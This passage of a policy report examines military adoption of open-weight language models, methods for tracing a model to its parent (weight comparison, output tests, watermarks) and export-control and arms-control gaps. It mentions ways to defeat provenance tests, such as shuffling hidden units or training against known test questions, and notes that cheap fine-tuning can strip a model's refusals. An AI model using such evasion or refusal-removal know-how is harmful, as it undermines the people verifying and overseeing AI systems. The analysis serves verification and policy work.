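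These projects make the PLA's interest look less unusual. Both countries' forces want private, adaptable models for many of the same office and planning tasks, and the South Korean project shows that a defense company will use a rival country's weights if they suit its needs. The project also suggests that the PLA's preference for Chinese models partly reflects policy and language, as well as quality.

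### The American contribution

Now that the PLA has turned to Chinese models, withholding American weights might deny it little. The models named in recent notices are capable, available in China, and mostly better suited to Chinese text than Llama was. Even if Meta had never released Muse Spark Open, the PLA would still have had DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM.

That conclusion holds only while American open models are no better than Chinese ones. The PLA would have reason to download a clearly stronger American model regardless of its policy on foreign technology, and Chinese companies could also build on that model. Distillation weakens but does not remove the protection gained by keeping a model's weights secret, because copying a model's answers is slower and less complete than copying its weights.

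Early American releases may also have helped to produce the Chinese models that the PLA now wants. DeepSeek made six smaller models by training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers, and published them alongside R1. The only one with 70 billion weights started from Llama 3.3. In the May 2025 notice in the table, a PLA laboratory asked for chips to run "DeepSeek-70B", so it was probably planning to use a descendant of Llama that Meta's ban on military use still covered on paper.

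The link to Llama is weaker for the main Chinese models. DeepSeek wrote in January 2024 that the detailed design of its first general language model largely followed Llama's, but it trained its own weights. Meta had described Llama's design in a public paper, so Chinese engineers could have copied the design even if Meta had kept the weights private. The published weights probably sped up their work by giving them a working model to test and modify, though nobody has measured by how much.

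There is stronger evidence for other American contributions. The House report attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models, and says American firms also help supply training data. McFaul and Bresnick emphasise chips, because DeepSeek and other Chinese developers trained many of their models on American-designed hardware. They argue that limiting those developers' access to computing power would also slow the PLA, which depends on what China's commercial laboratories produce.

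The open-weight releases of 2023 and 2024 may have helped China's developers, who had more to learn from them at the time. Chinese companies now publish strong models of their own, so withholding similar weights today would barely affect China's military. An American decision to withhold weights matters mainly for models well ahead of the Chinese ones, and Meta already keeps its most capable models closed.

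## How to tell that a military system was built on a civilian open model

Nearly all known cases of military adaptation became known through research papers, patent applications, company announcements and tenders. These are easy to collect and often name the base model, but they depend on the military's willingness to publish. Academics publish to advance their careers and companies advertise to win contracts, but an operational unit has little reason to do either. A government that disliked the attention could also order its researchers to stop naming foreign models. A lack of public documents naming a model is therefore weak evidence that an army does not use it.

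Documents can also be vague or wrong, as the conflicting accounts of ChatBIT's base model show. A technical test could settle such questions if the tester had access to the model.

### Comparing weights

The most reliable tests compare the weights of two models. A trained model's weights keep a trace of the random numbers they started from. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that this trace differs between models with different random starts, even if they learn from identical data. The trace also survives further training on material as varied as children's stories and computer code, so a fine-tuned model inherits it from its parent.

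Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this inheritance into a statistical test. Each layer of a Llama-type model contains thousands of hidden units, and each unit has its own row of weights. The order of the units is arbitrary, so if two models were trained separately, the first unit in one has no reason to resemble the first unit in the other. In a fine-tuned copy, it still resembles the parent's first unit. The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and checks whether the partners sit in the same positions, using the rank correlation

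r = 1 − 6(d1² + d2² + … + dh²) / (h(h² − 1))

where h is the number of units and each d is the difference between a unit's position and its partner's. If every unit pairs with its counterpart, r is 1, and if the pairing is random, r is usually close to 0. With only ten units, a random pairing would put all of them in the right place once in 3,628,800 tries. Real layers have thousands of units, and the test combines the evidence from all the layers. The result is a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would match at least this closely by chance.

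Zhu and colleagues tried the method on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture as the 7-billion-weight Llama. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values below about 10^-308, the limit of the computer's standard number format. One of the models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens after Llama 2. The tester can set the false-alarm rate by choosing how small a p-value to require.

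The test could also resolve the dispute about ChatBIT. It treated the first Llama and Llama 2 as unrelated. It matched Vicuna 1.5 to Llama 2, but not an early version of Vicuna built on the first Llama. Anyone who obtained ChatBIT's weights could run the same comparison.

A developer can defeat the basic test by shuffling the hidden units, which leaves the model's output unchanged. Zhu and colleagues designed a second version that resists shuffling and works across different architectures. It still detected a relationship after they retrained individual layers from scratch. This version has no exact guarantee against false alarms, but in tests on 141 unrelated pairs it behaved as if it had one. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) summarises weight matrices by their singular values, which do not change when the rows are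 shuffled. It reports that these fingerprints remain stable after instruction tuning, quantization and pruning (the removal of some weights).

Matching weights show that two models are related, but not how. Zhu and colleagues' method cannot distinguish a parent model from a sibling, so a PLA model that matched Llama 3.3 might come directly from Llama 3.3 or from the 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model built on Llama 3.3.

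Weaker measures of similarity can also lead to disputes without providing enough evidence to settle them. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) alleged that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B, citing a correlation of 0.927 between statistics of the two models' weights. Huawei denied it. Unlike a p-value, a correlation does not give the probability that unrelated models would score at least as high.

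### Comparing outputs

A tester who can query a model but cannot inspect its weights has to compare its outputs with those of other models. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) gave a suspect model and its possible parents the same short random prompts, and counted how often the suspect produced the same next token as each possible parent. Any two models agree some of the time, so they also measured the suspect's agreement with unrelated control models. They identified a model as a parent only if the suspect agreed with it significantly more often than with every control.

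If a suspect model matches Llama on 1,500 of 3,000 prompts and the closest control on 1,200, the gap of 10 percentage points is nearly eight times the standard error and very unlikely to be due to chance.

With 3,000 prompts per model, 90 to 95 percent of the test's positive results were correct, and it found 80 to 90 percent of the derived models. With more prompts, the test found more derived models but also produced more false matches, because it picked up similarities that had other causes. Choosing the prompts more carefully cut the number needed to about 500. The researchers used more than 600 models, but none had more than 4 billion weights, so ChatBIT would fall outside the tested range.

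The choice of controls also matters. With only four random controls, fewer than 10 percent of positive results were correct in the more varied of the two model collections. A specialised model needs controls from its own field. To test a military model, an outsider might therefore need other military models, which are hard to get.

In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) look for shared mistakes, much as a teacher might detect copying in an exam. They select 40 multiple-choice questions that the parent consistently gets wrong in a way that an unrelated model rarely does. They ask the suspect each question four times with the options in different positions, for 160 queries in total. On 770 pairs of models, Stemma caught 87.8 percent of the related pairs at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The test by Nikolić and colleagues caught 19.4 percent, but much of the gap came from differences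 in prompt format. When every model received plain prompts, Stemma caught 89.8 percent and the best older test caught 81.6 percent.

A false-alarm rate of 1 percent is still high when the test is used to accuse a government. If inspectors tested 1,000 military models and only ten were built on Llama, they could expect to flag about nine of those ten and about ten of the other 990. More than half of their accusations would be wrong. Zhang, Safronov and Martin call their scores statistical evidence and warn against using them as the sole basis for enforcement. They also assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test, but an army that knew the questions could train its model to answer differently.

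Shared training data can cause false alarms too. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) compared the candidate words inside models as they processed 250 fixed prompts. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, models trained separately on identical data scored 0.48, while fine-tuned versions of the same base model scored 0.39. By this measure alone, two unrelated models could appear more closely related than two that share a base model.

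*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that avoids this problem and can sometimes work from captured text alone. Models tend to memorize later training examples best, so a derived model retains slightly more of the later examples from its parent's training. If the parent's developer shuffled the training data at random, an unrelated model should not show this pattern. When the researchers could query the models, they found the pattern in more than 40 fine-tuned models, with p-values of about 10^-8 or less in all but six.

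The test is weaker when the tester has only text the model produced. One version needed several hundred thousand tokens even when the model was unmodified. Another needed only a few hundred, but in experiments on tiny models it stopped working after fine-tuning on about 1 percent as many documents as the original training. ChatBIT's fine-tuning was probably far lighter than that, so a batch of leaked reports might be enough to trace a model like it to its parent. However, the tester needs the parent's training data in its original order, which Meta has not published for Llama. Meta could run the test itself, and Alibaba could do the same for Qwen, but Alibaba has little reason to expose a Chinese military user.

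### Marks planted by the developer

Developers can also plant a mark in a model before release, such as a secret phrase that triggers an odd reply or a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović et al., 2025) evaluated the existing methods for open models and found that they were not durable against common changes such as fine-tuning, quantization and merging (combining the weights of several models). *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) still lists these changes among the weaknesses of many planted fingerprints.

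Some newer watermarks are more durable. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes one that its developers could still detect in all 57 tests, including deliberate attacks, across three models. In a model with 3 billion weights, it also survived fine-tuning on each of four datasets. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) presents the first watermark designed specifically to survive merging.

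Even a durable mark helps only with future releases, because a developer cannot add it to the copies of Llama and Qwen that armies have already downloaded. The developer must also be willing to add one, and a Chinese company would gain little by making the PLA's models easier for foreign governments to trace.

### Why distillation leaves a weaker trace

A distilled model starts from random weights or from those of some other base model, not from its teacher's. A weight comparison can therefore identify the base but not the teacher, and Zhu and colleagues explicitly count a distilled model and its teacher as independent. For example, PLA Unit 96941 trained a Chinese model on summaries written by GPT-3.5, and a weight comparison would have matched the result to the original Chinese model.

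Finding the teacher requires a different test. The method in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) picks the most likely teacher from a list of candidates, but it needs the student's weights and must be able to query each candidate. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) calls it "quite difficult" to detect distillation from the finished student alone. Comparing the student with an earlier version of itself makes detection easier, but a government is unlikely to have two successive versions of another country's military model. Candidate teachers may also have learned from one another, which makes it harder to single one out.

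*The Shape of Ownership* reports that a mark planted in a teacher model may pass to its student if the distillation data overlap a little with the mark's subject. But the teacher's developer must have planted the mark before anyone collected the teacher's answers for distillation.

### Getting access to a military model

Each of these tests requires the model's weights, the ability to query it, or a supply of its text. Outsiders can get none of these from a model on an isolated military network. Signals that leak from computers are a poor substitute. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) shows that encrypted internet traffic can reveal which version of a cloud model is answering, but an isolated network sends no such traffic. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes how to recover a model's words from the electromagnetic emissions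 of a small device. This requires measuring equipment close to the device and doesn't reveal where the model came from.

A leaked file is a more likely source of evidence. Zhu and colleagues used one to confirm that Mistral AI's Miqu-70B was related to Llama 2. Captured equipment is another possible source, since a crashed drone may still have a model's weights in its memory. However, the owner can encrypt the weights. The tests described here are also designed for language models, and a drone is more likely to carry a model that processes images.

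### The neutron test for Soviet missiles

Arms inspectors once solved a similar problem with sealed missile canisters. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The ban covered the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which could fly 10,500 kilometres. The SS-25 travelled in a sealed canister, which American negotiators feared might hide an SS-20. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, the negotiators relied on the fact that the SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 carried one.

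Three warheads emit a different pattern of neutrons from one. In the summer of 1989, an American team took benchmark readings at one base for each missile, and its Soviet escorts confirmed them. At later inspections, the Americans measured neutrons outside each canister while the Soviets watched, and both sides recorded the data. If the readings differed from the benchmark by more than 50 percent, the Soviets had to open the canister. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random and have it opened, even if every reading was normal.

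With this method, the Americans learned what they needed to know and little else about the missile. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) calls for AI monitoring to have a similar property, "filterability", so that inspectors can check compliance without learning unrelated secrets. Daley warns that a state afraid of spying will restrict access, which leaves more doubt about compliance and leads the other side to demand more access.

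*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) compares AI with these missiles and argues that no analogous measurement can detect an AI system's harmful behaviour before it occurs. That is fair for behaviour, but a model's descent is easier to measure. Both sides could download Llama and agree on a benchmark for a test such as Stemma. The inspected army could then run the 160 queries on its own model under observation and hand over only the answer letters, which would disclose few secrets.

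It is hard to prove that the army tested the model it actually uses. A technician can load a different model in minutes, whereas a Soviet crew could not change the warheads while inspectors stood beside the canister. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) similarly argues that inspectors would struggle to confirm that a weapons platform runs a particular model, because software is so easy to modify.

Cryptography could protect the army's secrets but would not solve this problem. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a fact about data without revealing the data, so an army might use one to prove that its weights did not match Llama's. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that earlier versions of such proofs for AI exposed the model's architecture. The proof would also cover only the weights that the army chose to submit. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements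 About AI Development* (2025), the most promising way to monitor every use of a model is to keep its weights at a few secure, monitored locations. That is not possible for a model such as Llama, whose weights have been published.

Even conclusive proof that a system descends from an open model would not prove military use, since a hospital's chatbot and ChatBIT may both descend from Llama. The neutron readings could distinguish the banned missile from the permitted one because the two carried different numbers of warheads, but military and civilian models can share the same ancestry. If an army runs Qwen unchanged, every test will give the same result for its copy as for a shipping company's. Inspectors would need other evidence, such as the fine-tuning data, the model's connections to sensors or weapons, and records of what people asked it to do. Finding the model on a military network might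 not settle the question, since one PLA procurement notice sought a model to help with medical records.

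## Existing rules that depend on use or on publication

Technical tests can trace a model's origin but cannot show how an army uses it. Lawmakers have already written rules that depend on military use, publication, or both. Export controls generally stop applying to a model once its weights are public, and the main agreements and laws on AI do not cover defense.

### The exclusion for published technology

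Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical information abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls items that have both civilian and military uses. BIS considers the destination and the user only if an item is "subject to" its regulations.

*§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), excludes from export controls unclassified technology and software that the public can get "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting a file on a public website is one of the listed ways to publish. Meta therefore needs no export licence to post a model's weights, even though the PLA can download them. The exclusion makes some sense for ordinary technical information, because a licence system relies on exporters to screen their customers,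 and someone who publishes a file has no particular customer to screen.

Llama's licences make it slightly less clear whether the model counts as published, because anyone who passes the weights on must attach Meta's terms, which might count as a restriction on dissemination. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, treats Llama as automatically published. That is probably right in practice, as BIS has said that it generally does not require licences to export open weights. It is harder to decide whether the first Llama counts as published, because its weights were leaked.

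The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate their export controls, takes the same approach. Its control lists exclude technology and software "in the public domain", and under a note to the lists, copyright restrictions alone do not disqualify an item. The European Union copies these provisions into binding law. In the text on EU Monitor, the exclusion for public software overrides the software controls in all the ordinary categories of the EU's dual-use list. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) records no change to the list's general notes. China is not a member, so the arrangement would not bind Alibaba or DeepSeek even if it covered published weights.

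Governments can keep control of published files. The US rule on published files has exceptions for some encryption software and for files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a firearm or its frame. The firearm exception is the closer parallel to model weights, because in both cases a download gives the user a working capability with no further help from the publisher. But governments cannot use the exception to recall copies that people already have.

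A similar exception for weights would probably face a constitutional challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a US appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. Weights are less obviously expressive, since a training program sets them and nobody can read them. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should still include First Amendment protections.

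### The 2025 control on closed weights

The United States came closest to a general control on weights in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created control 4E091 on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Exporters would have needed a licence for any destination, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 allied or partner countries, and BIS would have denied most other applications by default. The control also covered closed models trained abroad on chips made with US technology. If a Chinese company had trained such a model, the United States would have claimed authority over its export unless the company published the weights.

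BIS left out open-weight models because it knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations, judged the best of them weaker than the best closed models, and concluded that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being. Publication could let small research groups study the models' safety, for example, and small companies build products such as translation software.

The exclusion also covered any closed model trained with less computing power than a model as capable as the best published one. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to divert weaker weights when stronger ones were freely available. Each stronger open release could therefore also have removed some closed models from control.

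Even without the exclusion, the threshold would have missed many strong open models. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token (C ≈ 6ND), so a model that uses 42 billion weights for each token, as Muse Spark Open does, would have to train on about 400 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. Alibaba reported training Qwen3 on 36 trillion. The formula omits some later stages of training, but they would have to be enormous to close that gap.

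BIS also allowed a developer to fine-tune a published model and keep the new weights private without bringing them under the control, as long as the added training stayed within a limit. The limit was 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the computing needed to train a model as capable as the best published one, whichever was higher. The ChatBIT-sized fine-tuning calculated earlier takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, less than a millionth of 2 × 10^25.

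*The Open Weight Paradox* calls the control "largely symbolic" because of its exemptions. That is fair for military use of Llama, which the control would not have affected, but too strong for closed models, because a developer would have needed permission to store powerful private weights in many countries.

None of this took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it eighteen months later in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which notes that the government never enforced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the November 2026 rule removed control 4E091.

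### Controls on military users

US export law also has rules based on who will use an item and for what. BIS requires licences for certain exports to military users in China, and for any item subject to its regulations going to Chinese military intelligence. It also keeps an Entity List of organisations that need a licence to receive American items. All these rules apply only to items subject to the regulations, and Llama is not. The PLA's National University of Defense Technology can therefore lawfully download Llama under US export law, even though it has been on the Entity List since 2015.

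Section 744.6 of the regulations restricts support that Americans knowingly give to Chinese military intelligence, even if the support involves no controlled item. An American engineer would need a licence to fine-tune Qwen for a Chinese military intelligence unit, although the unit could get Qwen freely. The rule would not have affected ChatBIT, whose known developers all worked at Chinese institutions.

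In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied a rule on military users to closed models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds: a power to set interim controls on emerging technology, and the rule on diversion to foreign military intelligence. Anthropic could not screen out foreign users quickly, so it disabled the models for everyone.

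Lawyers doubted that the letter was valid. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export if the user received no technology or source code, and Congress was considering a bill to give BIS authority over remote access. An essay in the Harvard Law Review also questioned whether letting a foreign national use Fable "releases" the model. An Anthropic customer sued. DW reported that the department lifted the restrictions at the end of June after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks.

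A similar letter to Meta about a model it had already published would not legally restrict the weights, and Meta would have nothing to switch off. While the restrictions were in force, Representative Sam Liccardo asked in his office's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability.

It is less clear whether the department could stop a company from publishing a model for the first time. Weights are not "published" while they are only on the company's servers, so a letter sent at that stage might apply to them. The company could argue that posting the weights would put them outside the regulations, and the government could reply that the posting itself needed a licence. No court has decided the question for weights, and the Trump administration has shown little interest in testing it in court.

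### Open weights in US policy since June 2026

After the dispute with Anthropic, the White House drew up a framework under which companies can voluntarily submit closed models for review before release. It did not plan to publish the framework. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework explicitly states that it should not be read as restricting open models after their release. The administration has separately considered measures against Chinese open models, including Entity List designations and liability for American companies that host them. These measures would limit American use of Chinese models without changing the PLA's access.

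In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that open models need the same safety review as closed ones, because both can misbehave or help attackers. MacCarthy answers the objection that nobody can ban a file already in circulation by pointing out that most people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on American cloud services, both of which US law can reach. This is a good answer for ordinary businesses and some criminals, but a poor one for the PLA, which can use Chinese download sites and its own computers. MacCarthy partly concedes this by identifying foreign jurisdiction as the real enforcement problem and proposing cooperation with China to solve it.

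Review could still matter for military use if it happened before the first upload and a failed test kept a dangerous model from being published. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls, too, work only at the right chokepoints.

Computing power is one possible point of control. The November 2026 rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to foreign data centers that will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. It applies above a total processing performance of 12 million, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. An A100 chip scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, so the threshold is about 2,400 A100s. The rule could hinder a Chinese company training a large new model abroad,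 but not a fine-tuning job the size of ChatBIT's, which needs only one A100.

The rule also has a use-based exemption for systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media companies. BIS will therefore depend partly on data centers to learn what their Chinese customers do with the chips.

### The military exclusion in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for those who supply or use AI in the EU. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems to the extent that people supply or use them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies whether or not the system has been modified, and to any kind of organisation, including private contractors.

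Under Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a system sold for both military and civilian purposes falls under the Act. So does a military system that someone later uses for civilian work or policing, and whoever uses it that way must make it comply. If the French army lent an intelligence chatbot to the police, for example, the Act could apply to the police's use. But if an army adopts a system sold for civilian purposes, the military use falls outside the Act. This boundary depends on use, as a treaty's might, so a civilian system can become exempt without any change to its software.

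Developers of general-purpose AI models, such as Llama and Qwen, have separate duties under the Act. They must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53 exempts open-source developers from the first two duties. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines define "open-source" fairly strictly, excluding licences that restrict use according to a company's number of users. Apache 2.0 qualifies, but Meta's Llama licences seem not to, because they require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to seek separate permission.

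The open-source exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Their developers must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Publishing the weights does not end these duties, so the EU is stricter here than export law. But the duties do not pass to a foreign army that downloads the model. The EU's code of practice for developers focuses on risks such as cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction, and does not specifically require developers to assess whether an army could use the model to plan air strikes or jam radar.

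### When a modifier becomes a provider

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model may become the provider of a new model, with duties of its own. The Commission's guidelines suggest that this happens if the modification uses more than one third of the computing that went into training the original. In symbols, the condition is

C_mod > C_orig / 3

where C_mod is the computing used for the modification and C_orig is the computing used for the original.

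If ChatBIT's base was the 13-billion-weight version of the first Llama, training that base took about 7.8 × 10^22 operations, and the one-third threshold is 2.6 × 10^22. The assumed fine-tuning took 1.2 × 10^19, about 2,200 times too little. If the modifier trains every weight, the size of the model cancels out, so the group would have had to train on a third of the original trillion tokens to reach the threshold. At 500 tokens a record and three passes over the data, that is about 222 million records instead of 100,000. With Llama 2 as the base, it would take roughly twice as many records.

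The guidelines generally treat a language model as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10^23 operations. This threshold bears on the dispute over ChatBIT's base model because the 13-billion-weight version of the first Llama falls just below it, while the same size of Llama 2, at about 1.6 × 10^23, falls above it.

The one-third test was unlikely to catch military fine-tuning. The Commission wanted to spare the many small firms that adapt models, and it expected few modifications to reach the threshold at first. But the amount of computing used is a poor measure of how dangerous fine-tuning is. Removing a model's refusals or teaching it to write targeting reports takes little computing and can change its use completely. There are also two other obstacles to applying the Act to ChatBIT, since the group did not offer the model in the EU and built it for military intelligence.

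### The Council of Europe and the United Nations

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Under the convention, governments should ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 3 excludes "matters relating to national defence" entirely. Governments also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, but those activities must still respect international law.

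The convention does not define national defence or address what happens when a defence ministry adopts a civilian model. An army's use of Llama to plan operations is clearly outside the convention. A ministry's use of the same model to sort job applications is harder to classify, because the work is ordinary administration inside a defence body. The convention also has no rule on publishing weights.

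In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI research and a Global Dialogue in which governments discuss AI governance. The resolution limits both to the non-military domain, and neither can impose binding rules. The panel can still study open-weight models as a civilian technology, and its findings might be useful to military negotiators. The General Assembly has handled military AI separately, through a December 2024 resolution and its disarmament work. This division lets governments discuss civilian AI without settling their disputes over weapons, but neither process clearly covers the conversion of civilian models to military use.

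All these texts either do not cover military use or apply only when there is an event the law can regulate, such as an export, a sale in the EU or the provision of a service. A published model may reach a foreign army without any such event. Meta released Llama 2 lawfully, and AVIC's researchers could get the weights without dealing with an exporter and adapt them in China. No existing rule covers a published model all the way from its civilian release to that kind of use.

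## What open release does to a treaty boundary based on use

Governments could try to fill the gaps in existing law with a new treaty. The easiest to negotiate would probably regulate civilian AI and exempt military AI. Treaties already regulate toxic chemicals and nuclear material according to their use, with some success, but they rely on physical features that a downloaded file mostly lacks.

### Four conditions

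A treaty boundary based on use depends on four conditions: a supplier that can be held responsible, a transfer that can be recorded, a conversion to military use that is hard enough to give other states warning, and a use that they can observe. Uranium fuel for a power station illustrates these conditions. The seller is a known company whose government can punish it, and both governments record the shipment. Turning the fuel into a bomb would take special equipment and months of work, during which inspectors might notice that fuel was missing. One strong condition can make up for a weak one. For instance, if outsiders could see every military use, they would have less need to trace the supplier.

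Once a model's weights are openly released, the supplier can do very little to control their use. The US government can regulate Meta, but Meta cannot choose Llama's users or cut them off. Responsibility is also divided among more companies as others build on the weights. If the PLA laboratory that wanted chips for "DeepSeek-70B" got them, Meta, DeepSeek and the chip seller would each have supplied part of the system without dealing with one another.

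A website can log the time and network address of each download. But an army needs only one copy, which it can get from a mirror site or a contractor and then duplicate for every unit. Even a complete log of the billions of downloads of Chinese open models would not show which copies ended up on a military network.

A high conversion cost gives warning only if conversion takes longer than detection. If Tc is the time a state needs to turn a civilian item into a military one, and Td is the time other states need to notice, the warning time is

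W = Tc − Td

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, plans its inspections on this principle. It aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within about a month. For low-enriched uranium, which a state would have to enrich further to use in a weapon, the goal is about a year.

A rival would probably learn about the military conversion of a chatbot like ChatBIT only after it was finished. Training could have taken about a day on one chip, while Reuters reported the project roughly five months after the paper appeared. Collecting data and testing can add months, as the US Army found with TRACLM, but from outside that looks like ordinary office work. The same Army center also ran the open-weight model T0 unchanged on classified networks, which required no conversion. Rivals can still get warning of weapons by watching for flight tests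 of systems such as AVIC's jammer. Open release therefore removes warning mainly for planning, intelligence analysis and cyber operations.

Whether others can observe the use also depends on the task. Investigators can see where a drone strikes and may recover the wreckage, but they cannot see whether an officer used Qwen to summarise the reports behind the strike. Tests that identify which model a system was derived from cannot distinguish a military copy from a civilian one.

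### Distinguishability and integration

In 2023, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe proposed a general theory that uses two properties to explain why some technologies are harder to control than others. Distinguishability is how easily an outside state can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. States need more monitoring to catch cheating when distinguishability is low. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. If a technology is highly integrated, inspectors can learn about much more than what they came to check, so states are less willing to let them in.

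| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: best prospects | Warships: limits are possible with little or no inspection |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear material: limits are possible with intrusive inspection | Anti-satellite weapons: a "dead zone" for agreements |

Long-range missiles show that a technology can move between these groups. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for satellites and warheads, and a proposed missile freeze failed largely because Moscow refused the inspections Washington wanted. By the early 1970s, missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and launched from well-known sites. American intelligence could tell them apart, and the two governments agreed on limits without inspectors.

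Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and by the 1980s both armed forces and businesses depended on satellites. Inspections might have established what a spacecraft was for, but the Reagan administration feared what they would reveal.

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone. Their evidence suggests a serious obstacle to agreement but doesn't prove that agreement is impossible, since only five of the 24 technologies they studied fall there and politics also contributed to the failure of some of the talks. States reached a treaty on only one of the five, biotechnology, and it did not include inspections.

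Open release makes military AI harder to distinguish from civilian AI, because an army and a shipping company can run the same file. It also spreads AI further by making it free. It helps inspection in one respect, since an inspector can examine an unmodified copy of Llama without learning any secrets, but the examination doesn't show how the model is used. Evidence such as fine-tuning data and query records would show this, but it is what an army most wants to hide.

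### Hickey's four stages

In July 2024, Hickey, of OpenAI, applied the theory to foundation models, another term for large base models. Hickey argued that distinguishability varies over a model's life and examined it at four stages. The last column below adds what open release changes.

| Stage | Hickey's view of distinguishability | Effect of open release |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs: data, algorithms and computing power | Very low for algorithms, low for data, low to medium for computing power | The army needs no large training run, so it leaves no sign of one |
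| Model capabilities | Falls as models become more general | Anyone can test the base model, but not the army's private version |
| System: software and hardware around the model | Medium for software, high for hardware | A host's monitoring disappears, while military hardware stays visible |
| Deployment | Higher if military models specialise, lower if civilian progress carries over | An army can adopt each new civilian release |

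At the input stage, Hickey saw most promise in tracking computing power, because large training runs use a lot of electricity and give off heat that satellites and other sensors might detect. A foreign army that downloads weights doesn't need a large training run of its own. The detectable run happened earlier, perhaps in another country, as a civilian project. Hickey also noted that fine-tuning data reveal more about a developer's purpose than the huge general datasets used in pretraining, but an army can keep its fine-tuning data on an isolated network.

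The purpose of hardware is easier to judge than the purpose of a model. Hickey's example is Aegis, an American missile defense system that could stop short- and medium-range missiles but not Russia's longest-range ones. The United States could therefore present it in 2009 as a defense against Iran. A model that can reason about any missile's path doesn't show which missiles it is meant to stop, but the interceptors it would have to control still have a limited range. So the line between civilian and military use is clearest close to the weapon.

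For deployment, Hickey suggested comparing two rates of improvement. If civilian capability rises by x percent and military capability rises by y percent as a result, a ratio y/x close to 1 means the two are hard to separate. Hickey thought the ratio was low in 2024, because models were too unreliable for much military work and armies would have to test them and retrain staff. Llama 3's higher score than TRACLM's suggests that the ratio may have been higher for office tasks even then, but nobody has measured it for combat. The ratings in the table are also Hickey's judgements rather than measurements.

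### How the chemical weapons treaty uses purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows that a treaty can base a rule on purpose and still provide for inspections. Article II, on the website of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. It allows a water company to keep tonnes of chlorine for disinfecting drinking water but prohibits an army from keeping the gas to fill shells.

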